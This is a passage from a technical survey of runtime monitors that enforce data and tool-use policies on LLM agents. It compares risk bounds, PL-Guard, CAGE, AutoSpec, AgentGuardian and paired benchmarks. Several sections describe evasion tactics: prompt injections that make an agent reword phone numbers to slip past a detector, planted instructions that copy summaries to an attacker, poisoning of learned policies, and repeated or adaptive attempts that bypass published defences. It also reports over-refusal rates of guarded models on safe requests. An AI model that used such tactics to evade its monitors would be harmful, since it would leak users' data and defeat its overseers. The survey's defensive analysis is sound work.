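A company that assumes the facts are independent would calculate a risk of 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. If it blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more, it would let this one through. The limit applies to each call separately, so the company would also need a risk budget to control the total risk over many calls.

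In longer programs, the same fact can appear in several derivations, and adding up limits step by step may give too high an answer. The exact method considers every possible world x and looks for the probabilities μ(x) that make a violation most likely:

R* = max Σ μ(x), summed over the worlds in which the policy is violated

The probabilities must add up to 1, any world that contradicts the rules must get zero, and each uncertain fact's total probability must be within its limits. This is a linear program because the sum and all the constraints are linear in μ. For the two messages, the solver would find the table's second column and return 0.70.

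### A smaller calculation

The exact program has a variable for every possible world, so it quickly becomes too large to solve as the number of facts grows. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite program that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. With 40 facts, it uses 861 numbers instead of about a trillion.

Pairs are enough to express the rules because software can break any derivation into steps with at most two inputs. If "u and v" has probability M, then "u or v" has probability P(u) + P(v) − M. The program arranges all these probabilities in a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, because the average of the square of any combination of the facts can't be negative.

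The semidefinite program's result is never too low if the limits on the facts and the rules for the tools are right. Every real probability distribution gives pair probabilities that meet the program's conditions, but some sets of numbers meet them without belonging to any real distribution. The program therefore takes its maximum over a larger set than the exact one, so its result R*ₛ satisfies R* ≤ R*ₛ. This overestimate can lead the system to deny an action whose risk is within the company's limit, but not to permit one whose risk exceeds it.

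The constraints printed in the paper are looser than necessary because they don't require M to be at least zero. For the two messages, the program can set the probability that both are sensitive to −0.10 and return 0.80 instead of 0.70. Requiring M to lie between zero and the smaller of P(u) and P(v) would correct this without making any answer too low. The software probably includes a limit like this, since its test results were close to the exact ones.

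A company can lower the bound by adding what it knows about how the uncertain facts depend on each other. For instance, files from the same folder may tend to contain the same personal data. If the two messages are both sensitive at least as often as they would be if their sensitivity were independent, the bound falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

### Tests against the exact answer

Solko-Breslin and colleagues used 197 command-line runs from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 runs of tool-using agents from ATBench. The Intercode runs send no data out, so the team added a final step that shares the output. They generated the detectors' probability limits and the redaction failure rates at random. A monitor was supposed to block a run if the exact linear program put the run's worst-case risk at or above the risk limit.

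The tests therefore measure how closely each method matches the exact calculation, and not how often real personal data would leak. This table gives the share of such runs that each method blocked, at risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

| Method | Intercode | ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on each fact | 71.6% / 70.2% / 93.9% | 83.5% / 95.0% / 96.5% |
| Sampling, assuming independence | 60.0% / 70.2% / 63.6% | 88.4% / 91.9% / 78.7% |
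| Praline | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

The cut-off method did poorly even though the team chose the best of nine cut-offs for each benchmark and risk limit. Praline and the semidefinite program got perfect scores by design, because a method that never underestimates the risk can't miss a run that exceeds the limit. The share of their blocks that were correct is more informative. For the semidefinite program, it was 100% in every case except ATBench at a limit of 0.8, where it was 98.3%. For Praline, it was about 97–98% on Intercode, because Praline sometimes ran out of time and returned a looser bound.

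This measure, which the paper calls "utility", does not give the share of harmless runs that a monitor would let through. It also counts a run as harmless whenever its worst-case risk is below the limit. At a limit of 0.2, a run with a worst-case risk of 0.19 counts as harmless, although nearly one in five such runs might leak data.

The independence assumption explains less of the sampling method's poor results than one might infer from the table. In the main test, the sampler drew each fact's probability at random between its lower and upper limits, whereas the exact program could use the upper limit. In a further Intercode test, the team made the sampler use the upper limits too. It then blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of the runs that exceeded the three risk limits, respectively. The independence assumption alone therefore seems to have made it miss 4% to 17% of these runs.

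In that further test, the sampler also made the opposite error and blocked when it should not have. The team specified that all the input files were positively correlated and all redactions were independent, which lowered the true worst-case risk. The sampler could not use this information, and at a limit of 0.2 only 60.6% of its blocks were correct, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program.

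The semidefinite program averaged 221 milliseconds per run on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, while Praline averaged 1,015 and 7,227. Praline was faster on six tasks from its own benchmarks, which check whether cryptographic programs leak secrets through shared registers or memory. It took 330 milliseconds, compared with 1,927 for the semidefinite program. Both made every decision correctly on these six tasks, but the reference answers came from Praline running without a time limit.

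The team left out agent runs with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because the exact program could not handle them. An office agent that works all morning would quickly exceed that limit.

### Long runs and unfamiliar tools

Over a long run, the bound can rise to 100% and become useless. For example, a summary might draw on 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive. If the files were independent, the chance that at least one is sensitive would be 63%. In the worst case, exactly one file is always sensitive, so the chance is 100%. No sound method can rule out that case without information about how the files are related.

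Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same problem when they calculated the minimum reliability of a chain of agents. With four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum for the whole chain is zero. To raise this minimum, they measure how often the agents succeed or fail together. For one four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. A company could get similar information by testing its detectors on the same texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

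The bound also depends on correct rules for the tools. A copy command passes on whatever its source contains, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model some commands by hand, such as those that run other commands. They acknowledge that nobody can model an agent's own Python scripts in advance. A cautious monitor could treat everything a script produces as sensitive, but it would then block most emails that a code-writing agent tries to send to outside recipients.

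### When an attacker can make the detector fail

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence whether a detector or redaction tool fails, and they leave further validation of this assumption outside the scope of the paper. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of their threat model, in which the attacker knows the policy and can influence the agent's instructions and data. A detector that fails on 1% of ordinary texts offers little protection against an attacker who looks for texts on which it fails.

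The assumption is more plausible if the attacker can't choose the text that the detector examines. An outsider who wants the complaints file did not write most of it. But a prompt injection could tell the agent to spell phone numbers in words before sending them, and the detector would then examine text that the attacker had indirectly shaped. Running the detector on the file before the agent changes it would avoid this. The redaction tool would still be exposed if the attacker could add text to the file.

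A company can also test with changes that an attacker might make to requests, but the measured limit then covers only the kinds of changes the company thought of. R²-Guard caught every plain request in AdvBench but missed most of those that the TAP attack had reworded, so a limit based on the plain requests would have been badly wrong.

If the assumption fails, the semidefinite program still calculates correctly, but from a wrong input. In the summary example, an attacker who can make redaction fail every time raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 1. The summary is then sensitive with probability at least 0.9, and possibly 1, but the monitor still reports a probability of at most 0.3 and may allow the email.

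A rule that depends only on the recipient's address or a stored approval is unaffected, and the bound still covers accidental leaks. The company could also enter 1 as the upper limit for any failure that an attacker might cause. The monitor would then treat the redaction tool's output as being as sensitive as the original file. FORGE's provenance rule treats the summary the same way, so this setting would block the same useful emails.

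### Uncertain predicates in PL-Guard

PL-Guard, the system by Chatterji and colleagues, also passes uncertain facts through hard rules, but it does not bound the risk. It screens an LLM's answers to users, not its tool calls. For each predicate, a model reads the request and a draft answer. If the model assigns probabilities q₁ to "True" and q₀ to "False" as the next word, PL-Guard gives the predicate the probability q₁/(q₁ + q₀). ProbLog then applies rules such as these:

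```
unsafe_cyber_steps     :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps.
over_refusal_education :- prompt_benign_education, response_refuses.
```

PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting if any rule about unsafe answers scores above 0.5. Otherwise, it recommends answering helpfully if a rule about needless refusals scores above 0.5. The model that wrote the draft then writes the final answer and may ignore the recommendation, so PL-Guard is not a reference monitor.

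ProbLog multiplies the two probabilities in each rule. In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the model refuses. PL-Guard assigns a probability of 0.867 to the refusal and 0.621 to the context being harmless. The product is about 0.54, so PL-Guard correctly recommends an answer. But if each predicate had a probability of 0.7, the product would be 0.49 and the rule would have no effect, although it would apply if each predicate only had to exceed 0.5 separately. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the predicates are independent, which is doubtful because one model evaluates both from the same text. Without that assumption, the probability that both are true could be up to 0.7.

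PL-Guard also acts on the highest probability of any single rule instead of the chance that at least one rule applies. If eight rules about unsafe answers each have a probability of 0.3, PL-Guard uses 0.3, the lowest possible chance of at least one violation. That chance would be 0.94 if the rules were independent, and it could be as high as 1. Using the lowest value prevents many weak rules from raising an alarm together, but it is the opposite of the method by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, which uses the highest possible value.

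The test used XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. The safe requests often contain alarming words. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, generated all the answers, and a Qwen model judged them:

| Method | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests answered | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0% | 14.8 |
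| LLM judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30.4 |

Compared with the LLM judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but refused 23 more harmless requests. Chatterji and colleagues did not test a version that converts each predicate to true or false before applying the rules, so the result doesn't show whether keeping the probabilities helped. Adding detail to the policy did help a little. PL-Guard answered 2.0% of the unsafe requests with 4 predicates and 0.5% with 16, but using 24 brought no further improvement.

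The 0.5% is a single request, about obtaining another person's official record. PL-Guard gave "harmful request" a probability of only 0.060 and kept the draft, which directed the user to the appropriate government office. Chatterji and colleagues point out that the answer is arguably harmless. Explicit predicates are still useful here because a developer can see that the policy lacks one for records about other people and add it.

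The probabilities are uncalibrated, meaning nobody has checked whether predicates scored 0.7 are true about 70% of the time. A bound calculated from these scores would not be a guarantee. Before using the scores with the semidefinite program, a company would have to compare them with labelled examples and derive limits from the results.

An earlier use of ProbLog needs no threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply the probability that an agent will choose an action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In their driving example, accelerating towards a likely obstacle has only a 0.28 probability of being safe, so the car accelerates less often. This suits training, where the agent can learn from the adjusted probabilities. It would not suit the office policy, because the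 agent could still send a forbidden email, though less often.

### Checking every plausible result with CAGE

A tool can also return a record that is out of date or has the wrong label. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) handles this uncertainty without probabilities. Given the record that the agent received, its monitor considers every record that could plausibly have been the correct one, and allows the action only if the policy would allow it for all of them.

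In their example, an agent wants to approve a transaction. The record gives a risk score of 0.46 and names a credit check as its source. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The source label may be wrong, and the correct score may differ by up to 0.10:

| True source | Score 0.46 | Score 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check | Allow | Allow |
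| Sanctions screen | Allow | Refuse |

A monitor that checks separately for a wrong label and a wrong score would approve the transaction, because neither error alone would change the decision. CAGE refuses the transaction and refers it to a person, because both errors together would change the decision. Delattre and colleagues prove that checking labels and numbers separately can't guarantee safety in general. In this example, separate checks fail for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

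CAGE lists all the possible labels and then checks the whole range of numbers for each. If the policy consists of simple numerical limits, this check is exact and takes less than a microsecond. If the policy exists only as examples of good and bad decisions, CAGE uses a trained classifier. One version limits how fast the classifier's output can change, so that a decision with a large enough margin can't flip within the allowed range. Another adds random noise to the numbers many times and requires the classifier to approve a high enough share of the noisy copies. Both guarantee only that the classifier's decision is stable, not that the classifier has learned the right policy.

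Delattre and colleagues tested CAGE on 10,000 cases based on real payment data. In 6,032 of them, the policy allowed the action for the record received but not for every plausible record. A monitor that checked only the received record allowed all 6,032 actions, a 32-billion-parameter LLM acting as a judge allowed 92%, and the exact version of CAGE allowed none. The results for the monitor and CAGE follow from how the cases were defined, so the test mainly shows how common such cases can be. In samples not built around the limits, 3.5–12% of decisions passed both separate checks but failed the combined one.

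The same problem exists in published rules. French income ceilings for social housing depend on the zone, and the open-source project OpenFisca has coded them. In generated cases near those ceilings, a check of the received record approved all 1,773 applications that a wrong zone and a small income error could together make ineligible, while CAGE approved none. Delattre and colleagues also looked for documented cases in deployed agent systems but found none, and they do not claim to know how often the problem occurs there.

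This caution leaves many decisions to people. On ordinary traffic, the exact version approved 57% of decisions about payments and 46% of those about system telemetry. The versions with a trained classifier approved only 2–14%. Another test used a policy of stopping real fraud, which no simple formula defines. The version with limited output changes approved 72% of honest transactions but, under attack, also approved 41% of fraudulent ones. The version with random noise approved only 4.4% of fraudulent transactions under attack, but it also approved only 40% of honest ones.

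CAGE's guarantee requires the correct record to be among the records it considers plausible, which is often untrue for old data. Risk scores for the same payment card could drift beyond the allowed 0.10 after about ten seconds. Letting CAGE accept older records raised the share of wrong approvals from 1.8% to 7.1%, even though every approval was correct for all the records CAGE considered. A compromised tool could also break this requirement by returning a fabricated record far from the true one.

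CAGE would not work well with a personal-data detector. The detector could plausibly have missed something in nearly every message, so a monitor that refused whenever any plausible fact broke the policy would refuse almost every outside email. The method by Solko-Breslin and colleagues can distinguish a 1% chance of a leak from a 40% chance. It also follows data through a whole run, whereas CAGE certifies one decision at a time and could approve both emails about complaint 41.

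## Where the rules come from and how to test them

Every monitor described so far enforces a policy that somebody supplied. It can fail because the engine applies the policy incorrectly, or because the policy doesn't match what its writers meant. Proofs like those for Cedar and Agenra address only the first problem. If the office policy still lists a web domain that the company has sold, even a verified engine will let customer data go to the new owner.

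*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) cites data exposures at Dow Jones and Verizon as failures of the second kind. The cloud systems followed their settings, but the administrators were mistaken about what those settings allowed.

An experiment can show that a system enforces its policy without showing that the policy is correct. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports that no unsafe action got through, but the policy came from the same labels used to grade the trials, so the result showed only that the system enforced the policy. The researchers repeated the attacks with a hand-written policy that didn't use the labels, and again nothing unsafe got through. They acknowledge that this still doesn't establish that the policy is correct, since the same group wrote both versions.

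### Rules written by people

People can misread a policy they wrote themselves, even when they know what they want it to do. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics stored on AWS. The policy allows everyone to read every file, then forbids reading any file except those that match two patterns. A reader has to combine the permission with the exception to the ban to work out which files are public.

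Vatsa and colleagues gave such policies to 41 graduate students and software engineers. One policy contained several narrow statements and a broad one that opened all the stored files, and 25 participants described its full scope correctly. In another task, two policies were worded differently but allowed the same requests. Only 18 participants recognised that the second policy added no access, and only 16 recognised that it removed none. The participants had moderate experience with AWS, so specialists might do better.

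### Rules translated by language models

Companies often have their policies in handbooks already, and an LLM can translate these into rules, as o1 did for AgentSpec and GPT-4o for ShieldAgent. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) lists recurrent errors in such translations, including lost qualifiers, wrong scope, nested exceptions and conditions that appear elsewhere in the document. Applied to the office policy, they could look like this:

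| Error | Resulting rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | Allow the email if the user has approved any message | One approval covers every later email |
| Wrong scope | Apply the ban only to suppliers | Customer data can go to a journalist |
| Missing exception | Block all outside email with customer data | Approved messages fail |
| Predicate that nobody can evaluate | Allow the email if the recipient has a legitimate need | The decision depends on a guess |

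A missing exception is usually discovered because the employee complains, but the first two errors may go unnoticed until data leaks. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which tested translation on 372 statements about access, counts missing prohibitions and incomplete conditions as security-critical errors. It concludes that interpreting the statements is harder for LLMs than writing the policy code.

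Vatsa and colleagues tested how well LLMs understand policies by having a model explain each of 587 AWS policies and then reconstruct the policy from its own explanation. Grok 3 did best, reconstructing an equivalent policy in 93.7% of cases. The weakest reasoning model, from the Claude family, did so in 36.0%, even though its explanations were highly consistent. The reasoning models also predicted whether a policy would allow particular requests. They were right only 59–68% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50% because half of the requests were allowed. Newer models may well do better.

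One way to find translation errors is to turn each rule back into plain language and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this method on inserted errors, and it caught 98.3% of the wrong resources, 95.0% of the wrong actors and 86.7% of the wrong actions. But in the translator's real output, the method missed five errors, all in well-formed rules that stayed close to the original wording. In three of these rules, the translator had dropped a condition, as in the first row of the table.

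Another approach is to check the generated policy against formal requirements, as *AutoCedar* (2026) does for Cedar. The formal requirements must then be correct too. Existing collections of written requirements had no correct Cedar policies to compare with, so *AutoCedar* built 200 cases by starting from formal specifications, compiling them into Cedar and having an LLM rewrite the specifications as ordinary requirements. Each case therefore has a known correct answer, which a company's handbook may not have.

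Vatsa and colleagues describe a paradox in using an LLM to translate a specification into rules. Ordinary software can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without an LLM, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the LLM's version against. This is a little too pessimistic, because a manager who can't write a complete specification can still decide whether a particular email should go out. A set of such decisions can be used to test rules, or an algorithm can learn rules from them.

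### AutoSpec revises rules after mistakes

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start from expert-written AgentSpec rules and improve them with recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The labels could come from users who approve or reject tool calls. The system uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that separate labelled examples. It works in a loop:

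1. It replays the runs and classifies a run as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it.
2. It collects the mistakes, which are safe runs that the rules flagged and unsafe runs that they missed.
3. A solver looks for the smallest combination of existing predicates that is true of the missed runs and false of the wrongly flagged ones.
4. From these predicates, the system generates possible edits. An edit can add a condition, an exception or a separate rule, or remove a condition.
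5. It tests each edited version on all the labelled runs. If the best version has a higher score than the current rules, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the loop ends.

The score is mainly F1 (precision and recall combined). One of the paper's examples is a rule about deleting files:

```
before:  destructive_os_inst(e)

after:   (destructive_os_inst(e) AND NOT is_temp_file(e))
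         OR uses_shutil_rmtree(e)
```

The first version of the rule flagged harmless deletions of temporary files, so AutoSpec added an exception. The rule also missed deletions through `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that removes a whole folder, so AutoSpec added a second branch to catch them. Read literally, the exception doesn't apply to that branch, so the new rule would block a program that uses `shutil.rmtree` to clear a temporary folder. Another round could correct this mistake if enough labelled runs contain it.

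The learned rules apply to single events, so they can miss leaks that take several steps. In another example, the solver learns that a run is dangerous if the agent reads credentials and contacts an outside host. These actions happen at different steps, but the definition requires both predicates to be true of the same event, so the rule, read literally, would miss the leak. Ma and colleagues leave such cases to predicates that examine earlier steps, but a developer has to write these because AutoSpec only combines existing predicates. It therefore could not learn to recognise "the dentist in Leiden" as personal data unless some predicate already distinguished such phrases from harmless text.

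The tests used 191 runs of a code agent and 100 of a simulated household robot. The expert rules for the code agent caught 97.4% of unsafe runs, but only 54.4% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. The robot's rules raised no false alarms but caught only 32.7% of unsafe runs. Ma and colleagues report that AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robot.

The AutoSpec paper describes these as results on runs not used for learning, but the counts don't fit. The robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, and the code figures imply 38 unsafe runs for the expert rules but 48 for AutoSpec. A separate test is more reliable because it learned rules from 70% of the runs and evaluated them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.96 for code and 0.84 for the robot. The robot's new rules missed about one in nine unsafe runs, and one in five of the runs they flagged was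 safe. The code score may still be too high, because GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe runs from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates.

### AgentGuardian learns from normal use

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns what an agent may do rather than what it may not. During a staging phase, people use the agent normally while software records its tool calls. AgentGuardian uses these records to build a graph of which tool directly followed which. It also groups similar calls and derives text patterns and numerical ranges for each group, and an LLM merges the patterns into a short list. After staging, a call may run only if it follows an allowed path through the graph and its inputs match at least one group.

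One learned policy lets a research agent read text files in two folders between 07:33 and 20:25. In one of the folders, the file names must start with "ai" and end with "-2025". These limits only reflect what happened during staging. Nobody decided that the agent should stop reading at 20:25 or ignore files from 2026, so someone has to review the limits before they become policy.

The team tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, it learned from 60 normal inputs and was then tested on 40 more and 10 misleading ones. It caught 18 of the 20 misleading cases and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 normal ones. Another six normal runs failed because the agent's model made something up, such as a file name. With only 20 misleading cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% (Clopper–Pearson, 95% confidence).

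Recording more examples of use can only widen a policy's numerical ranges, but it made AgentGuardian's text patterns narrower. With 10 examples, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text, while with 60 it was more specific. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns still cannot reliably distinguish harmless free text from malicious instructions. In the office, a pattern could restrict the recipient's address, but it would not recognise a customer in the summary.

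### When the recorded runs contain an attack

AgentGuardian assumes that nobody attacks the agent during staging. If a planted instruction makes the office agent copy every summary to an attacker, the learned policy may accept the attacker's address as normal. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Leaving out rare inputs would exclude an attack that happened once, but not one hidden in a template that the agent reads every morning. It would also exclude legitimate yearly tasks.

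An attack can also make a policy too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a single poisoned run could leave a defence with a lasting, overly broad rule that refused legitimate requests, but only if the agent had followed the planted instruction.

AutoSpec depends on the labels being correct. If a hurried employee approves a dangerous call, the run counts as safe, and AutoSpec may add an exception that allows similar calls in future. A company could limit the damage by setting some prohibitions that the algorithm cannot change and requiring a person to approve any revision that permits new calls. Progent already uses a solver to identify such revisions when an LLM updates its policies.

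### Paired tests

If a test contains only attacks, a monitor that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Adding ordinary tasks helps, but the monitor may still succeed for the wrong reason. For example, blocking every message about a customer would look like a good policy if none of the ordinary tasks involved customers.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore pair a forbidden use of information with a permitted one in the same scenario. Let D be 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the permitted use succeeds and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is

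C = (1 − D) · A

A pair for the office policy could consist of the same summary to the same supplier, with and without the employee's approval:

| Monitor | Without approval | With approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Allows everything | Sent | Sent | 0 |
| Checks the approval | Blocked | Sent | 1 |

A monitor that blocked half of all calls at random would average 0.25. Scoring each pair before averaging prevents successes in one scenario from offsetting failures in another.

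Some pairs contain two records of the same kind, only one of which the agent may disclose. A check that looked only for sensitive types of content usually withheld the forbidden record, but it scored zero because it didn't preserve the permitted one. The score rose to about 99% when the system identified the particular record and ordinary code enforced the permission. In 2,304 runs, no forbidden value was disclosed word for word. The test did not count paraphrases, so it provides little evidence about cases like the dentist in Leiden.

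Zhang and colleagues also split protected records among several agents. For example, one agent holds "12" and another holds "34", which together form the access code 1234. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Each method completed 459 of 480 permitted actions. A similar pair of forbidden and permitted actions could test whether a monitor catches the second email about complaint 41 without blocking an unrelated one.

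The combined check works only if it recognises which record the pieces belong to. When 15 agents each held a piece, it failed to recognise the record in 19 of 168 cases, and the system then allowed the action. Blocking every unrecognised action would prevent this, but would also stop some permitted actions, which would count as failures in the paired score.

Paired scores also help to interpret gains in task success. In 24 scenarios based on AgentDojo, the monitor reduced forbidden actions from 21 to none, and the benchmark's count of successful tasks rose from 9 to 21. But the agent made the exact legitimate call that the task required in only 5 scenarios, with or without the monitor. In one saved run, the agent created the requested lunch appointment either way, but the benchmark failed the unmonitored version because the agent also forwarded a private email. The monitor improved the result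 by preventing that side effect.

Chance can also distort a comparison, since an agent may propose different calls on different runs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids this by recording the agent's request once and replaying it under four policies from the same starting state, so any difference in the decision comes from the policy. The test has 128 attack scenarios but only 16 harmless ones, so each harmless scenario wrongly blocked would add 6.25 percentage points to the false denial rate.

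### Dead rules, contradictions and excessive permissions

Some faults can be found without running the agent. Cedar's analysis, for instance, finds permissions that no request can satisfy. Vatsa and colleagues found that 41 of their 587 AWS policies allowed no requests at all, although most of the 587 were artificially altered. A solver can also show that two rules conflict, but it can't determine which should take priority. For example, one rule may require keeping every complaint for seven years while another requires deleting complaints on request.

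A rule can pass these checks and still never fire, perhaps because nobody has tried the forbidden action, or because a developer renamed `send_email` to `send_message` and the trigger no longer matches. The logs look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, a company can keep two test calls for each rule, one that should violate it and a similar one that shouldn't, and replay both whenever the tools or the policy change.

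Other policies work as written but permit too much. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, shows reviewers what a policy allows. It translates the policy into a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the names of the resources the policy lets people access, and turns this into a text pattern. The musician's policy gives a pattern of more than 4,000 characters. An LLM then shortens it:

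```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

The LLM may have changed the meaning, so the tool compares the two versions by model counting, which calculates how many names each pattern accepts without listing them. If X and Y are the sets of names that the exact and shortened patterns accept, their similarity is

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

A value of 1 means that the patterns accept the same names, up to a maximum length. If J falls below a chosen threshold, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. For 546 AWS policies, the shortened pattern was an exact match in 497 cases and had little or no overlap in 27.

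J can be high even when the summary contains a serious error, because it counts every name equally. If a policy lets the office agent write to 1,000 addresses and the summary omits only the attacker's, J is 0.999. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for reviews where security is critical. With unrestricted text, the count also depends almost entirely on the longest names. If any of 95 characters can appear in each position, about 99% of names of up to 100 characters are exactly 100 characters long.

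The tool can also summarise the requests that a new version of a policy allows and the old one did not. In the study with 41 participants, 16 recognised without the tool that a rewritten policy removed no access, and 38 did with it. Everyone attempted the task without the tool first, so practice may have helped, but Vatsa and colleagues calculate that it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### When the user changes the instructions

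A correct permission can become wrong during a task. Suppose a user approves an agent's booking of flights for two passengers, A and B, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. If the monitor keeps both approvals, the agent may book B's old flight. If it cancels both, the user has to approve A's flight again.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records what each permission depends on. The graph contains the user's instructions, facts from trusted sources and values derived from them, each with a version number. When B's date changes, the software invalidates B's selected flight and everything else that depends on the date, but A's approval stays valid.

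The monitor then checks the next proposed action. It authorises the action if all the required facts and permissions are current, and blocks any action that breaks a business rule the user can't override. If something is missing, the monitor looks for a minimal repair, meaning the smallest set of facts or approvals from which it can restore the rest. For example, if B's new flight costs $120, the monitor asks the user to raise B's limit and doesn't mention A. The limit changes only if the user sends an authenticated response, so text planted on an airline's website can't raise it.

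Some consequences need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, she loses $152, and her approval of the payment doesn't cover that loss. Just before the call runs, the monitor checks again that every fact and permission it relied on is still current.

Wang and colleagues tested the graph with three models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Without a guard, the agents made an unsafe change in 75 of 492 task runs. The number fell to 41 with AgentSpec and to 8 with the graph. Task success was at least as high as without a guard in five of the six combinations of model and domain. LLM reviewers judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements.

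Ordinary conversations may contain few changes of instruction, so the team also built ClosureBench, which changes permissions or facts before checking a recorded action. Each method could obtain a limited number of missing facts or approvals:

| Method | Completed safely with up to 4 answers | With up to 8 | Unsafe cases with up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approvals | 25.0% | 25.0% | 702 |
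| Discard all approvals and start again | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Ask for everything missing | 69.4% | 83.3% | 0 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 91.7% | 100% | 0 |

Asking too many questions used up the allowance before the agent could complete some permitted actions. The team designed both the changes and the alternative methods, so the figures show why selective repair helps, but not how often real users would benefit.

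Repair must also produce an action that the new policy allows. When Zhang and colleagues changed a policy during a task, one attempted repair blocked the outdated action but did not complete the newly authorised one. The agent completed the new action only when the system reread the current policy.

For the office agent, suppose the employee approves a summary for the packaging supplier and then asks for another month's figures. Her choice of supplier still stands, but her approval of the text does not. The graph can distinguish the two only if a developer has specified that the approval depends on the text. If the developer forgets to make it depend on the attachments too, the agent could replace an approved attachment with the complaints file and send it under the old approval.

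## Deterministic and probabilistic enforcement compared

Once a company has written and tested its rules, it has to choose how to enforce them. A deterministic monitor uses only recorded facts and fixed rules, while a probabilistic monitor compares a probability with a threshold. People who prefer the deterministic method are usually concerned about attackers.

### The argument from repeated attempts

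Their argument has three premises:

1. Attackers can choose some of the text that the agent and its detectors read.
2. A statistical check gives the wrong answer for some inputs.
3. Attackers can try again after a failure.

If all of these hold, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get a forbidden call through, so a statistical check can't guarantee that the agent obeys the policy. Suppose a detector wrongly passes 1% of forbidden emails and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 459 attempts it exceeds 99%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise classes defences that only make prompt injection less likely as heuristic, and concludes that they can't provide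 deterministic guarantees.

For an agent that reads email or web pages, it is hard to dispute that attackers can choose the text it sees. Whether they can keep retrying depends partly on the operator. With a limit of three attempts, the detector that misses 1% of attacks would let an attacker through only about 3% of the time. But such a limit is hard to apply to someone who can plant text in many documents or target many users.

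Treating repeated attempts as independent is also a simplification. If a detector always gives the same text the same score, resending a blocked email achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than chance. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

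However, deterministic checks also give wrong answers. Aljumaily and colleagues built four deterministic monitors and tried 33 attack variants on each, such as adding a recipient to a list or disguising a web address:

| Monitor | Attack variants admitted |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions limited to the task, with a rule on confidential data | 1 of 33 |

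The monitor with simple checks is as deterministic as the others, so an attacker who finds one of its 18 gaps can exploit that gap every time.

In a further test with real models, Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attacks on each of two small Qwen2.5 models. Behind the task-limited monitor, the smaller model attempted the attacker's call in 64% of runs and the larger in 84%. The monitor let the call through in 1.3% of runs with the smaller model and 7.7% with the larger. A probabilistic defence, which marked untrusted text and added an LLM detector, reduced the share of runs in which the models obeyed the attacker to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, so it did better than the deterministic monitor on the larger model.

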